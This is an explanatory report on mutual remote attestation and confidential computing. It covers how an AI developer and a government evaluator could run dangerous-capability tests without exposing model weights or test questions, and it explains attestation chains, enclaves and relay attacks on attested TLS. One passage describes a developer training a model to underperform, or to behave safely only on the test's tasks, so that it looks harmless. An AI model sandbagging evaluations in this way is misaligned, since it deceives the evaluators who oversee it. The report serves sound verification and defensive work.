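# Mutual remote attestation between provers and verifiers

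## The two parties and what each wants to keep secret

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of the code it loaded when it started. Businesses that rent computers from a cloud provider use it to gain some assurance that the provider cannot read their data or secretly run a different program. In mutual attestation, two parties who distrust each other both get this evidence before releasing any secrets, then let a program compute on material that neither shows the other. AI governance researchers are interested in it because it might let a government check an AI company's claims, or two rival states check each other's, while the models and tests stay private.

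Suppose a developer has trained a large AI model, and a government institute wants to test how well the model answers questions about making biological weapons. The institute has a private set of questions on dangerous knowledge, and a program will put them to the model and score the answers. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that are needed to run the model, and the institute will not hand over its questions. Neither will run the other's program on its own secrets without knowing what the program does, because code that can read the weights or the questions can also copy them and send them somewhere.

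Evaluators and AI companies already face this problem. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe it from the inside in *Double Blind Evals*, since most of them work at Google or at OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on private data. If a developer has published its model's weights, an evaluator can avoid the problem by downloading them and running the test on its own machines. With a proprietary model, either the company must risk sending out its model or the evaluator must risk disclosing "the test" to the "tested", according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

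### What each side stands to lose

A developer's weights are an enormous investment, and a thief who copied them would get the model without paying for its development. The thief would also gain any dangerous abilities the model has and could run it without the developer's safeguards. The code that runs the model may contain trade secrets as well. Some evaluators do receive direct access to weights for particular high-stakes tests. Trask and colleagues say these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, often as employees, and know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights in readable form just to keep its test questions private.

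The institute's questions need protection for two reasons. One is that the questions themselves may be dangerous. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may need to contain some of that insight to work. A good question set, with its marking scheme, could be useful to someone who wants to develop such weapons.

The other reason is that a test loses its value once the party under test has seen it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the situation to a student who has peeked at the exam. This often happens by accident, when test questions end up in the text a developer uses to train its next model. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Xu and others that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. The usual way of testing a proprietary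 model makes leakage easy, because the evaluator sends questions through the developer's online interface and they arrive on the developer's servers in plain text. The developer can promise not to record them, and may well keep that promise, but the evaluator has no way to check.

Ordinary leakage of test questions usually raises a model's score, but a developer cheating on a danger test to make its model appear harmless would want to lower it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) names two ways to do this: training the model to underperform on the specific tasks in the test, or training it to behave safely only on those tasks. The model would fail the institute's questions but might still answer them if they were reworded, so the institute would learn very little from a low score.

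### Prover and Verifier

Harack, Trager and colleagues use arms control's names for the two roles in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Prover tries to show that it is following a rule, and the Verifier examines the evidence. If the rule bans releasing any model that scores above an agreed mark on dangerous knowledge, the developer is the Prover and the institute is the Verifier.

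In a treaty, each state usually plays both roles. Suppose two rival states adopt the same rule. Each has to show that its own model stays below the limit, and each also wants to put its own questions to the other's model. Each therefore has both a model and a question set to protect. Each also has to consider that the other's scoring program may be a tool for spying, and that the model the other state presents may be a decoy. Harack and colleagues assume that states will try to demonstrate compliance while looking for ways around the checks. They use the cryptography term "covert adversary" for an actor that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it.

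Such parties face what the Oxford report calls the transparency-security tradeoff. The Verifier needs information to confirm compliance, but the Prover believes that sharing this information will make the Prover less secure. An inspector counting nuclear weapons at a military base may also learn where the base is weak. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers could use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks would have required collecting information, perhaps including trade secrets, from the civilian biotechnology industry.

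The severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it is unrelated to the agreement, and how much the Verifier's intelligence services already know. A method that revealed only compliance might involve no tradeoff. Computation looks attractive for this reason. Harack observes that human inspectors notice and remember things, whereas code can be written to keep and transmit only what the job requires. The scoring program could release a single number and delete the rest. Because a state may not want its rival to know how capable its model is, the parties might prefer a program that reports only whether the score is above or below the mark.

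### The tools in plain words

The proposals rest on a handful of ideas from cryptography and chip design, most of which predate the current interest in AI.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a well-designed procedure, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the institute changes one comma in its question set, the hash changes completely. A hash of the code and settings that a machine or enclave has loaded is called a measurement.

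A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The developer could publish a hash of its weights in March. In June, a program with access to the weights under test recalculates the hash, which won't match if the developer has substituted different weights. A bare hash hides only data that nobody can guess. If the institute committed to a single "yes" or "no" with a bare hash, the developer could hash both words and compare. Practical schemes therefore mix in a secret random number. Commitments also allow spot checks, in which a Prover commits to a thousand files and then reveals the five that the Verifier picks, making the rest more credible without disclosing them.

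Public and private keys come in linked pairs. The owner gives the public key to everyone and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. The institute could encrypt its questions with one particular machine's public key, and a developer that intercepted them on the way could not read them.

A digital signature also uses such a pair. The owner calculates the signature from a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A chip with its own private key can sign the measurement of the program it has loaded. The institute can then check the signature from another continent, provided it has good reason to believe the key belongs to a genuine chip. Normally, the manufacturer provides that reason by issuing certificates for its chips' public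 keys.

A record with a valid signature may be out of date. The developer might load the agreed program on Monday, save the signed record, and present it again on Friday while running something else. To prevent this, the institute sends a nonce, a fresh random number, on Friday and requires the signed record to contain it. Monday's record cannot contain the nonce because it was signed before the nonce was sent.

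An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual method: the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. A technician who copied the memory of a running enclave would get encrypted data. According to Trask and colleagues, the provider of the computer and the manufacturer of the chip could still defeat the protection by working together, so the user has to trust that they won't. A company renting a server may find this easy to accept, but a state may not if the manufacturer is based in a rival country.

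Confidential computing means running programs in enclaves that can produce remote attestations. The standard illustration is a pair of millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, names the larger and deletes everything. Both check the signed measurement to confirm that the enclave holds this program before they send in their balances. The developer and the institute have a similar problem, with weights and questions in place of balances. Theirs is harder because each may want to contribute code that contains secrets of its own, whereas the millionaires can read every line of their program.

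The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, uses "Verifier" for the component that appraises a machine's evidence and "Relying Party" for whoever acts on the result. In the example, both the developer and the institute rely on the evidence and need something to appraise it, so the Prover would have a verifier in that sense too. To avoid confusion, "Verifier" with a capital letter here always means the party that checks compliance, "appraiser" means the checking software, and "attester" means the machine or enclave that produces the evidence.

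### What confidential computing might let the two sides do

Harack and colleagues claim three benefits for confidential computing. The Prover and Verifier can review each other's code, because the enclave can show both of them the code that either submits. Each party can also hide the sensitive parts of its code and data from the other while still permitting tests on them. Finally, cryptographic commitments make it hard to falsify any component, so each side can know that its code is running on the right objects even when it cannot see them. In the example, the institute would learn that its questions had gone to the model the developer had committed to, and the developer would learn that the scoring program was the one it had approved.

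They go further in their summary, suggesting as an aspiration that competent parties who check one another in this way might also establish that the tools and data inside the system are not secret attempts to undermine it. This matters a great deal to a developer that has to allow test material it cannot see into the same system as its weights.

There is some practical evidence for the more modest claim. The Oxford report cites a 2024 trial, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, that used public stand-ins for both sides' secrets. Google's 2026 pilot used a proprietary model and unpublished prompts. Neither trial tested the technology against a hostile state. Harack and colleagues say confidential computing may not be robust enough for agreements between states, since a state with strong cyber capabilities could find flaws in it and use them to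 steal the hidden data or corrupt the result. In 2026, Harack was more specific, saying it is probably good enough for commercial models and other work of low to medium sensitivity but should not be assumed sufficient for state secrets. On that view, the developer and the institute could be fairly confident in the technology, while the two rival states would have much less reason to trust it.

Even with perfect chips, verifying that the other side is complying means answering several questions that need different kinds of evidence. Attestation most directly shows which code ran. If the measurement matches and the signature is valid, the institute knows what the enclave loaded.

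Attestation does not show that the code is acceptable. A scoring program can match its agreed measurement exactly and still contain a line that sends the weights out over the network. Somebody has to read the code, or restrict what it can do, before the matching hash is useful.

A commitment shows that the model in the enclave is the one the developer named in March, but it cannot show that the developer has no other model elsewhere. A developer that meant to cheat could have committed to a harmless model from the start. Harack and colleagues note that, in general, a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of many kinds. Their hope about hidden tools concerns what the parties use within the system, not an undeclared machine in another building.

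## How a remote machine proves which code it is running

Before the institute sends its questions, it needs to know what the remote machine will do with them. That machine is probably in the developer's or a cloud provider's data center, and whoever runs it can make ordinary software report whatever they like. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a report to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes about itself. A flight recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. In remote attestation, the sealed part is a secret key and some circuits that a manufacturer builds into a chip. The machine's owner should not be able to change them.

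### Recording each layer before it runs

A computer starts in stages. A short program in read-only memory runs first and loads a bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the kernel then starts the applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the result before handing over control. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, use this sequence to explain layered attestation. (RFC 9334 is the number of the RATS architecture, the engineers' reference document from which the term "attester" comes.)

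A malicious bootloader could misreport the kernel, but it cannot erase the record of itself, because the read-only program made that record before the bootloader ran. Nothing measures the read-only program, so the institute has to trust the manufacturer's account of it.

The measurements usually go into a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite. To extend it, the chip joins the old value to the new measurement and hashes the two together:

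new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the two strings are joined end to end. The register returns to a known starting value only when the machine resets, so its final value depends on every component loaded and the order in which they were loaded. Machines normally keep a separate log of the individual measurements, and the appraiser can repeat the calculation from this log to check whether the result matches the register.

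A toy example shows the effect. Its hash function takes two numbers, multiplies the first by 31, adds the second, and keeps only the last three digits. Each component is a two-byte file, and the register starts at 0. In the altered version, one byte of the bootloader is 7 instead of 6.

| Component | Original bytes | Measurement | Register | Altered bytes | Measurement | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
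| Firmware | 40, 9 | 249 | 249 | 40, 9 | 249 | 249 |
| Bootloader | 25, 6 | 781 | 500 | 25, 7 | 782 | 501 |
| Scoring program | 80, 3 | 483 | 983 | 80, 3 | 483 | 014 |

The scoring program is identical in both versions, but the final value changed from 983 to 014. An institute that expected 983 would refuse to send its questions.

The toy rule has a weakness that real hash functions lack. The altered bootloader measures the scoring program, so it could report 452 instead of the true 483. Since 31 × 501 + 452 = 15,983, the register would end at the expected 983, and the institute would not notice the change. With a function such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, nobody knows a practical way to find a false measurement that would bring the register back to the expected value.

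Many machines also use secure boot, in which each startup stage checks the next one's digital signature and starts it only if the signature is valid. This keeps out code that the manufacturer never signed, but not necessarily an old version with a known security hole, which may still carry a valid signature. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing when AI models run, need attestation as well as secure boot. Attestation lets a user check which firmware a chip has loaded and refuse outdated versions.

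### What the chip signs

The institute now sends its nonce, the fresh random number that prevents the developer from reusing an old report. The chip returns a signed report containing the measurement, the nonce and usually a hash of data supplied by the measured program.

The institute could not safely send anything without that last item. Typically, the program creates a new pair of keys inside the enclave and has the chip include a hash of the public key in the report. The institute can then encrypt its questions with that key and know that only the measured program can decrypt them. Without the hash, the developer could forward a genuine report with its own public key, then read the questions the institute encrypted with that key.

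The same field can tie a result to the machine that produced it. Sokolov tried this with a software emulation of a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements and signs them. He put a placeholder for the AI model's hash into one of the registers, then had the emulated TPM sign the registers along with a nonce and a hash of the recorded outcome. His checking program accepted the unaltered report and flagged a mismatch when he changed the placeholder. It rejected an old report replayed against a new nonce, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. The institute could therefore ask for a second report at the end of the test, containing a hash of the score, so that the developer could not later swap in a lower one. The experiment shows only that the signing and checking steps work, since it used no protected hardware and did not hash a real model file.

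The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the institute chose the number, but it doesn't show when the machine took the measurements, which may have been at startup weeks earlier.

### Checking the report

RFC 9334 calls the machine under test the Attester and the institute the Relying Party. The chip's manufacturer is the Endorser, which vouches for the key that signs the report and for the chip's ability to measure code correctly. A Reference Value Provider supplies the measurements expected from an acceptable machine. The appraiser applies its owner's policy to all of this information and gives the Relying Party the result.

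The policy may require every measurement to equal a reference value, or it may accept a range, such as any firmware from a certain version onward. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, names three essential checks: the signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match a trusted reference, and the nonce must be fresh.

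Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM Research, reconstructed the many steps these checks take on a real chip, Nvidia's H100 GPU. Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique identity key fused into the silicon. This key signs a certificate for another key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. Three further certificates connect the chip's identity to Nvidia's root certificate, making a chain of five.

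The appraiser discards the root certificate that the GPU's driver provides and uses its own copy, because a corrupted driver could supply a false root with a matching chain beneath it. The appraiser then verifies each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

If the chain is valid, the appraiser requests the report, which has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. The appraiser uses these versions to download signed lists of expected values from Nvidia, checks the signatures and compares each record with its expected value. If any record does not match, the GPU is not in an expected state. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to "ready"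 and start sending it work.

Nvidia supplies the chip, its keys, the revocation service and the expected values. An institute that runs the appraiser on its own computer therefore still depends on Nvidia for nearly everything the appraiser uses. But no manufacturer can supply the expected hash for the scoring program, so the developer and the institute have to produce it themselves, from code that both have accepted.

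Who runs the appraiser also matters. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "passport" model, in which a machine obtains a signed verdict from an appraiser and shows it to anyone who asks. In their "background-check" model, the machine gives its raw evidence to the Relying Party, which passes it to an appraiser. An institute that distrusts the developer would presumably ask for the raw evidence and run the appraiser itself.

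A complete certificate chain shows that the report came from a genuine chip of a certain make, but it doesn't show that the chip is the one in the building the institute inspected last month. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The remedy is to record the public keys of particular devices in advance and accept reports only from those devices.

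### What different chips measure

The procedure above is broadly the same everywhere, but the amount of software behind a measurement varies widely. The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. The table leaves out the chip's circuits, which are part of that base in all four cases.

| Technology | What the report measures | Software the reviewer has to trust |
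|---|---|---|
| TPM | The startup sequence of a whole computer | Its firmware, bootloader, operating system and applications |
| Intel SGX enclave | The initial contents of part of one application | The code inside the enclave, plus Intel's microcode and signing enclave |
| Confidential virtual machine (AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX) | The initial contents of a virtual machine | A complete operating system and its applications, plus the manufacturer's firmware |
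| Nvidia GPU | The GPU's firmware and security settings | Nvidia's firmware, plus a driver that the GPU does not measure |

A TPM signs whatever values other components send it, so its evidence depends on the firmware that sends the first value. It also provides no enclave, so an administrator may still be able to read the memory of a machine with a perfect TPM report. A TPM would therefore not be enough to protect the developer's weights or the institute's questions.

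Intel's SGX has by far the smallest trusted base of the four. It sets aside encrypted memory for an enclave and keeps out every other program on the machine, including the operating system. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) explains how the enclave gets its report signed. The enclave first produces a local report that other enclaves on the same processor can check. A special enclave written by Intel checks this report and replaces its authentication code with a signature that outsiders can verify. A reviewer still has to trust Intel's undisclosed microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

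Confidential virtual machines protect more software at once. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor can run several on one physical machine. On AMD's processors, a separate security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents into a "launch digest", which in the SEV-SNP version also covers the memory layout. Earlier versions could attest only while the virtual machine was starting, but software in an SEV-SNP machine can request a report at any time. Intel's TDX also measures the initial contents and adds registers that the virtual machine can extend as it loads more software.

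The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that confidential virtual machines shrink the trusted base, since the physical machine's operating system and startup firmware can no longer read or tamper with what is inside them. This is an improvement over a TPM, but the reviewer has a whole operating system to check that SGX would not require. The Linux kernel's source code runs to tens of millions of lines, and although any one build uses only part of it, that is still far more than anyone could read for one test.

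The size of the trusted base matters because a flaw anywhere in it might leak the weights or the questions. A capable reviewer could perhaps read a two-thousand-line scoring program in a few days and get a fair idea of what it does. Nobody can do the same for the operating system underneath, so the two sides would have to strip it down or rely on other people's audits. They would also have to repeat some of the work after every update, since any change to the code produces a new measurement.

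According to Gu and colleagues, the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs works only with a confidential virtual machine. The developer and the institute therefore can't get the benefit of SGX's small trusted base if their model needs these GPUs.

The GPU's own software poses a different problem because most of it is secret. Gu and colleagues found that the only open-source component of the system was the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel. They had to infer much of the rest from patents, presentations and experiments. Nvidia's patents and one presentation differ on which of the GPU's internal processors generates the attestation report, and the researchers could not resolve this from outside. They say the difference does not affect the process for users. Still, an institute could confirm that the firmware's hash matches the one Nvidia expects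 and have no way to read what the firmware does.

### Joining the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

In the running example, the scoring program runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) and the model mostly on a GPU, so evidence about only one of the two chips would leave a large gap. A user reported running into this gap in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The user loaded a modified kernel module and expected attestation to fail, but it passed.

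A reply in the thread explained why. The GPU's report covers its VBIOS, its fuses (settings fixed in the hardware) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly, although its reference files include "driver" measurements. The driver runs on the CPU, so the CPU's evidence has to cover it. The driver holds the keys that protect data on the way to the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak them.

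The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine and measures it, including the GPU driver. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the driver and the GPU's firmware then carry out a key exchange, which gives them a shared secret key without sending it over the connection between them. Software in the virtual machine then requests the GPU's report and has it checked. Programs can run on the GPU only after the check succeeds.

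If the CPU's report shows that the virtual machine contains a trustworthy driver and a trustworthy GPU-checking program, the institute can rely on that program's result for the GPU. The institute can also ask for both reports and appraise them separately. Intel documents a version of this arrangement in which its own service appraises the virtual machine and Nvidia's appraises the GPU. RFC 9334 calls such a system a "composite device", in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on.

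The CPU and GPU reports must both come from the hardware running the model. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could run the model on an unprotected GPU and forward a report from a genuine one. The encrypted session is meant to prevent this, since the driver that requests the GPU report also holds the session's keys. But the institute can rely on this only if the CPU's measurement includes the driver. A virtual machine often loads drivers from disk after it starts, and the launch measurement does not automatically cover files on the disk, so the measured kernel has to check those files against a hash that is part of the measurement.

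### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report describes code as it was when it was loaded. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence. The institute can use the measurement to infer what happens later only as far as the measured code restricts it. If the scoring program can only read questions, run the model and output a number, the institute knows a good deal about the rest of the session. It knows very little if the program accepts scripts or downloads plug-ins, because the measurement stays the same whatever that added code does.

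The startup measurement can miss the model itself, because weights are data that a program usually loads after the measured startup has finished. Sokolov notes that attesting a particular model version requires an added step that measures the model, which not all deployments include. In the example, the scoring program would have to check the weights against the developer's commitment from March. Otherwise, the report would show that the right program had run, but not on which model.

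A matching measurement doesn't show that code is good or free of bugs. The Trusted Computing Group says a hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. Bicakci makes a similar point about his proposal for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. An attested record could show that the declared model and marking scheme had processed an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

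The report also covers only the machine that produced it and has no bearing on what the developer's other GPUs are doing.

### What it costs and who offers it

Most of the slowdown on a GPU comes from moving data. Usually, the CPU encrypts data and puts it in a shared "bounce buffer", and the GPU copies and decrypts it. Data returning to the CPU goes through the same process in reverse. Computation inside the GPU runs much as normal because Nvidia protects the GPU's memory with access controls and does not encrypt it.

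The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the workload. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and that encryption cuts the transfer rate from 50 gigabytes a second to 5. Loading the model would take 20 seconds instead of 2, but only once per session. Each question after that is a few kilobytes of text, so encrypting it would add only a tiny delay. A model too big for the GPU's memory would slow down much more, because parts of it would constantly move back and forth. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer by encrypting the connection directly, which is faster but requires a CPU that also supports it.

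Large models often need several GPUs. In Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, one virtual machine can control eight GPUs, but the data passing between them is unencrypted. The Blackwell generation encrypts that data. The multi-GPU modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe support at most eight GPUs per virtual machine, so a model spread over more would presumably need several virtual machines that check one another.

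Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, offers GPU servers with confidential computing and remote attestation, as do American companies. Organizations can also build their own. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives the example of a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight GPUs, all in confidential mode.

AI providers have been slower to offer attested inference, which lets customers check what code and model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 22, 2026. None of the four offered such attestation through the interface customers use to query models. Google and Amazon had enclaves among their general cloud products but had not connected them to their model services. Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI. He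 rates the technique "near-term", or roughly two to three years away on his scale, and attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology.

These findings probably understate what is available. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that it mostly resells OpenAI's models with extra controls for businesses. But according to Bicakci, Microsoft runs a confidential inference service inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy that specifies the approved model, software and system prompt versions, which is very close to what Ansari was looking for. Bicakci also says that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, which seems to contradict the survey. Both accounts can be right if Anthropic has described a design without selling a product based on it.

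For two rival states, security is a bigger problem than availability. Ansari also rated each technique against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as the company that runs the model or the person who uses it. He judged attested inference adequate against two of the twelve and partly adequate against six. He found none of the twenty techniques in his survey, including attested inference, adequate against a state-level adversary that runs the model itself.

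## How two machines attest to each other

A signed report lets the institute check the machine that will receive its questions. The developer has the same reason to check it, because the machine will also hold the developer's weights. Both sides can get their evidence in two ways.

Each party can run its own enclave. The developer's enclave holds the weights, the institute's holds the questions and the marking scheme, and neither sends anything confidential until it has checked a report from the other. Alternatively, the parties can share one enclave. Each gets a report from it, uses its own computer to check the measurement, and sends its secrets encrypted with the enclave's public key. The shared enclave never checks the parties' computers, so this is one-way attestation done twice, but both parties still get evidence before they release anything.

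The shared enclave suits the running example better. With two enclaves, the questions would still have to go to the developer's enclave for the model to answer them, so the institute would gain little by running its own. The two sides would also have two programs to review instead of one. In a shared enclave, the scoring program should contain both parties' public keys and reject any weights not signed by the developer and any questions not signed by the institute. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* describes a commercial platform with roughly this design, in which several parties compute on their private data inside one confidential virtual machine that they reach over an attested connection.

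The drawback is that both secrets end up in one machine, which somebody has to house. Two rival states might each refuse to let their weights leave the country, and they would then need two enclaves that attest to each other. Two-way attestation is also necessary when a model is too large for one virtual machine, because the virtual machines holding its parts have to check one another before they exchange data.

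### The handshake, message by message

To communicate privately, two enclaves need a secret key that nobody else has. They can create one over an open network with a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In a toy version, each enclave raises 2 to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 29. The developer's enclave picks 5, computes 2^5 = 32, and sends the remainder, 3. The institute's enclave picks 8, computes 2^8 = 256, and sends the remainder, 24. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power. Both 24^5 and 3^8 leave a remainder of 7, which is now their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only 3 and 24. Anyone could work out the secret powers from numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on today's computers at the sizes that real systems use.

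The exchange produces a shared secret with whoever is at the other end, and attestation has to establish what that is. Ménétrey and colleagues describe a protocol for Arm chips that does this in three messages. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, specifies exactly what each report should contain. Combined, the two accounts give the following handshake:

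1. The developer's enclave generates a fresh nonce and a fresh key pair. It sends the nonce and the public key (the 3 in the toy version) to the institute's enclave.
2. The institute's enclave generates its own nonce and key pair and calculates the shared secret. It asks its chip for a signed report with a hash of the exchange in the data field, then sends back the report, its nonce and its public key.
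3. The developer's enclave appraises the report. It checks the signature, the certificates and the measurement, recalculates the hash from the values it has seen, and compares the two. If everything matches, it sends a report of its own, made in the same way with the institute's nonce.
4. The institute's enclave runs the same checks. Both enclaves then derive an encryption key from the shared secret, and only now does either send anything confidential.

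In Imamura's version, the hash in the institute's report would be

H(developer's nonce || institute's public key || developer's public key || VK)

where VK is a value that both enclaves derive from the shared secret. The nonce shows that the report is new. The public keys and VK tie it to this particular exchange, so it is useless in any other.

Imamura ran the exchange between two short Python programs, which used software emulations of a TPM and accepted each other's signing keys without checking certificates. The trial therefore shows that the messages work together, but not how well they would resist an attack.

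### Relaying an honest machine's report

As in one-way attestation, the hash of the keys stops the developer from passing off an honest machine's report as its own. Suppose the report left out the hash. The institute connects to a genuine enclave in the developer's building, but the developer has placed another computer on the line between them. This computer picks its own secret power, 11, and sends the institute the remainder of 2^11, which is 18. It also passes the institute's nonce to the enclave, which returns a genuine report containing the nonce.

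The report passes every check. But the institute has combined its secret with 18, so it shares the key 16 with the developer's computer and no key with the enclave. The developer reads the questions, forwards them to the real enclave over a second connection and sends back the real score. The institute gets a correct result and has no reason to suspect anything.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. The key hash prevents its simple form, because the enclave would have calculated the hash with its own public key, 3, while the institute had received 18.

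A weaker binding puts a long-lived key in the report, typically the one the server uses to prove its identity on every connection. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an attacker can then succeed only if a private key leaks. But an attacker with the stolen key can sign a new Diffie-Hellman number on an ordinary computer, and the enclave's report will still match because it contains the same long-lived key. Tying each report to the numbers that protect one connection prevents this.

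### Attested TLS and its flaws

Developers usually add attestation to Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts connections to websites, rather than write such a handshake from scratch. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate for its name. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attested Secure Channel Establishment* that this establishes trust only in the other side's network identity. A certificate for the developer's domain would not identify the program running there. Intel's RA-TLS, introduced in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), added attestation evidence to the connection, and several other designs have followed.

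*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) sorts the designs by whether they produce the evidence before, during or after the TLS handshake. Sardar has also led most of the formal analysis of these protocols, using mathematical models to search for attacks.

In the first attack, diversion, an attacker redirects a client's connection to any machine that runs the same software in an enclave. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols that allow this, RA-TLS and a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs control of the network and the attestation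 key of any one machine in the world. A thief who extracted a key from a single chip in a private laboratory could therefore impersonate the enclave that the institute meant to reach.

Diversion is possible when the evidence doesn't uniquely identify the hardware, so the institute can prevent it by accepting reports only from a device it has registered. Some attestation schemes make this check impossible. Ménétrey and colleagues explain that Intel's older EPID signatures show that a processor in a particular group signed, but not which one.

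Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) studied relay attacks in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of binding evidence to a TLS connection during the handshake. These used nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or some combination of the three. None reliably tied the evidence to the keys that encrypt the application's data. Products from Meta, Edgeless Systems and Cocos AI used some of these bindings. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

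This result warrants caution because the model assumes that the attacker already has the private key that the enclave's software uses in the handshake, which a well-built enclave should never reveal. The model also covers only the server's attestation, not a two-way exchange. The document is a working draft by advocates of attesting after the handshake. Its list of 14 published advisories counts some flaws more than once because they appear in several databases or products.

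But the finding has held up well so far. The ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted the paper, and Cocos AI has published an account of the finding that lists its own product as affected. Another vendor, Privasys, abandoned its in-handshake design in September 2026. The finding assumes a stolen key, but an attacker may be able to guess the key instead if the software generated it badly. Sardar and colleagues mention a flaw that could make some AMD processors return poor random numbers while reporting success.

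They recommend completing the TLS handshake before attesting, and including in the report a value that depends on the finished session's shared secret. In the toy relay, the institute and the developer's computer share the secret 16, while the developer's computer and the enclave share 15. A report based on 15 will not match what the institute expects, even if the developer has stolen the enclave's long-lived key.

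Gu, Chen and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. Their system, TLSLatch, puts a hash of the server's one-time Diffie-Hellman number in the report. None of the seven bindings in the ProVerif study contained that number, so the study is not evidence against this approach. TLSLatch can also attest in both directions, and it labels each hash "client" or "server" so that nobody can pass off one side's report as the other's. Its security proof assumes that the operating system and TLS software inside the enclave generate the one-time secrets properly and keep them there.

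The standard is unsettled. The vulnerable IETF proposal was withdrawn in July 2026, and a revised one, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August. Sardar and colleagues argue that its new binding still permits relays because it includes no shared secret. Expert opinion has changed quickly. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar himself recommended attesting during the handshake because it combined high security with low delay. A developer and an institute setting up a test now would be wise to choose a design that binds each report to the session, and to have somebody model the two-way version before relying on it.

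### Two programs that contain each other's hashes

In a two-way handshake, each enclave needs the other's correct measurement in advance. Storing these measurements in the code, the obvious place, creates a circular dependency. Nobody can finish program A without B's measurement, or program B without A's. Correcting the measurement in one program changes that program's own hash, which makes the measurement stored in the other wrong.

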